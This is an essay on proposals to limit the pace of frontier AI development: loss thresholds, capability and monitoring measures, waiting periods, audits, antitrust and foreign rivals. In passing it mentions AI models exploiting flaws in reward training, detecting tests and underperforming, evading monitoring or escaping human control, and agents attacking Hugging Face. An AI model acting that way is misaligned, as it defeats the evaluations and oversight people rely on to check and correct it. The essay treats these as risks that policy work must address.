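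On 29 September the leaders of six large technology companies signed a White House accord on "super intelligence". Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. It is voluntary, though Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* says the White House was considering giving it legal force. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord supports the first of Amodei's steps but does much less for the second, because better supervision does not by itself slow development.

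### A limit on pretraining loss

A workable pace limit needs a number that companies can measure and agree not to exceed. Training compute, the obvious candidate, has become a poor guide. Faisal reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, the level at which California's frontier-AI law begins to apply.

Pachocki proposed basing limits on pretraining loss and other measurements instead. Developers would adopt the same limits and promise not to cross each one until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specific milestone. Loss takes little compute to calculate, and it has remained useful while many benchmarks became obsolete, as Lorica notes. Pachocki published OpenAI's figures, which helped its competitors, and wrote that he did so because shared safety measures were urgent.

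He also listed four weaknesses of loss as a measure: companies' figures are hard to compare, loss isn't tied to particular dangers, it doesn't capture progress after pretraining, and nobody knows how low it can go. Because loss isn't tied to particular dangers, it is hard to decide where to set the limit. Yudkowsky, quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss.

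Kaplan replied on 4 December with three objections. The first is that a limit on loss can stop the wrong model. The table applies an invented limit of 0.89 to OpenAI's older models, using the losses and Anthropic's capability scores that Faisal reports.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 | Yes |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 | Yes |
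| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 | Yes |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 | No |

The limit blocks GPT-4.5 but lets through two more capable models. Three versions of Claude Sonnet show the same weakness in the limit, since their losses are nearly identical but they score 130, 133 and 140.

His second objection is that companies could easily cheat by changing how they train a model so that its loss looks worse while its abilities stay the same. Larsen and colleagues think auditors would catch crude tricks, but that honest changes in training method would be harder to judge. If a company starts training models to predict several tokens at once, it is unclear whether a worse score on predicting one token counts as cheating.

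Kaplan's third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers riskier. A model trained by reward can learn to exploit flaws in its tasks instead of doing what its developers intended. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese account of Kaplan's post, adds that Anthropic has thousands of training environments for this stage and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents.

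Larsen and colleagues raise a further difficulty they call overhang. If a limit stops companies from training better models but not from discovering better methods, unused discoveries pile up. Suppose OpenAI stopped at its latest loss of 0.76 for six months while its research continued at the 2026 rate. When the limit ended, it could go almost straight to 0.68, the bottom of the range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities. The jump would probably be smaller in practice, because researchers can't fully test a method without training large models. Rivals could also steal the unused methods, or one company could break the agreement and move ahead very quickly.

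They still favour the limit. A delay followed by faster progress can be worthwhile if people use the time well, and a simple standard can be improved once it exists. They would also like it to restrict research on better training methods. They don't expect a limit on loss to hold for long without other measures, because existing base models may already be good enough to produce a superhuman AI researcher through later training alone.

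### Kaplan's alternative

Alongside loss, Kaplan would track a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These measures are closer to the dangers people care about. Lorica agrees that AI's share of the work and progress in monitoring deserve at least as much attention as the usual performance figures.

But each measure has a weakness that loss does not. A capability index becomes uncertain as models approach full marks on its benchmarks. A test of whether a model can evade monitoring is unreliable if the model detects the test and underperforms. METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic and could not say precisely how much AI had sped up the company's research. Using all the measures together is better than relying on any one, because a company would find it hard to hide progress on all of them, but it also leaves more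 room for argument over whether the company has crossed a limit.

Kaplan also links these measures to a proposal by Amodei that avoids some of this difficulty. After training a model that advances the frontier, a company would wait a set number of days before using it for AI research. An evaluator would only have to check when training finished and who used the model, not how capable it was.

How much such a wait slows research depends on how fast research is already going. Suppose each generation of models takes three months to build, and work on it cannot begin until the previous one is ready to help. A 30-day wait makes the cycle about four months, so there are three generations a year instead of four. If AI later cut the building time to one month, the same wait would halve the pace, and however fast AI became, there could be no more than about 12 generations a year. A fixed wait is a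 mild limit now but would become a strict one in an intelligence explosion. It would slow research less if older models could do much of the work. The new model would also exist throughout the wait, so someone could steal it or a company could decide to use it early.

### Who checks the limits

An agreement to limit the pace of AI development does little if companies can't check whether their rivals are keeping it. The most developed way to check is to embed evaluators inside companies, and Anthropic has begun working with them. METR's assessment at Anthropic gave the public an independent conclusion, but Anthropic redacted so much of the evidence that a rival deciding whether to slow down would have to trust METR's word.

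In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that it is too early to talk about verifying companies' safety claims. Auditors can check a company's accounts because accounting has settled rules, but there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Companies also don't make standard claims about this that anyone could confirm or refute. A high score for good behaviour may only mean that training taught the model to do well on that test. Her criticism applies less to simple limits such as a waiting period than to claims that a model is safe.

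Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but asks why the industry should regulate itself. Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei proposed slowing the race down. A shared limit could help preserve Anthropic's lead, and Amodei himself presents it as a way to gain time without giving up commercial advantage. The limit could still be a good idea, but Anthropic's interest in it is a good reason for someone other than the leading companies to set and enforce it.

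### Antitrust law and rivals outside the agreement

Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to restrict what they produce, and an agreement to delay better models can look much like that. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement. Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow waiver for safety talks, while Sam Altman said companies need not wait for one to work on safety. Most of the antitrust experts a business group consulted in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

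A company can still set its own limits, which is one attraction of Pachocki's proposal that each developer adopt them individually. The law is much less of an obstacle if a government imposes the limits, but companies would then have to wait for legislation.

Even a legal agreement among American companies would leave out their foreign competitors. Raschka calculated in December that Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. Epoch AI had put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. If the leading American companies made no progress for a year and Kimi's developer kept its present pace, the developer would close a three-month gap in three months and be nine months ahead by the end of the year.

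This is probably too pessimistic, because trailing developers learn from the leaders' models and methods, and would have less to copy if the leaders slowed down. The leading companies also have stronger models they haven't released, so the true gap is larger than three months. Amodei wants to keep restrictions on exports to China to protect the American lead. But the year or two he hopes for is longer than any of these gaps, so it would require China's cooperation or a much larger lead. The White House has set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. However, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety at about the time he announced the accord with the technology companies (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026).

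### Limits aimed at the wrong danger

Noah Smith says in his introduction to the Institute for Progress' *Should we pace AI self-improvement?* that the biggest question in the debate is whether to curb the use of AI to design better AI. He thinks the debate puts too much weight on whether an intelligence explosion happens.

If Smith is right, a limit on self-improvement could succeed and still leave people exposed. It would not make today's models any worse at hacking and would not have stopped the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Slower progress would give defenders more time to repair their software, but this would help only if they used it. Thresholds for particular dangers fit Smith's view better, because they apply to a model that can help make a biological weapon no matter how its developer built it. But they depend on tests hard enough to show what the model cannot do, and evaluators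 are running short of those.
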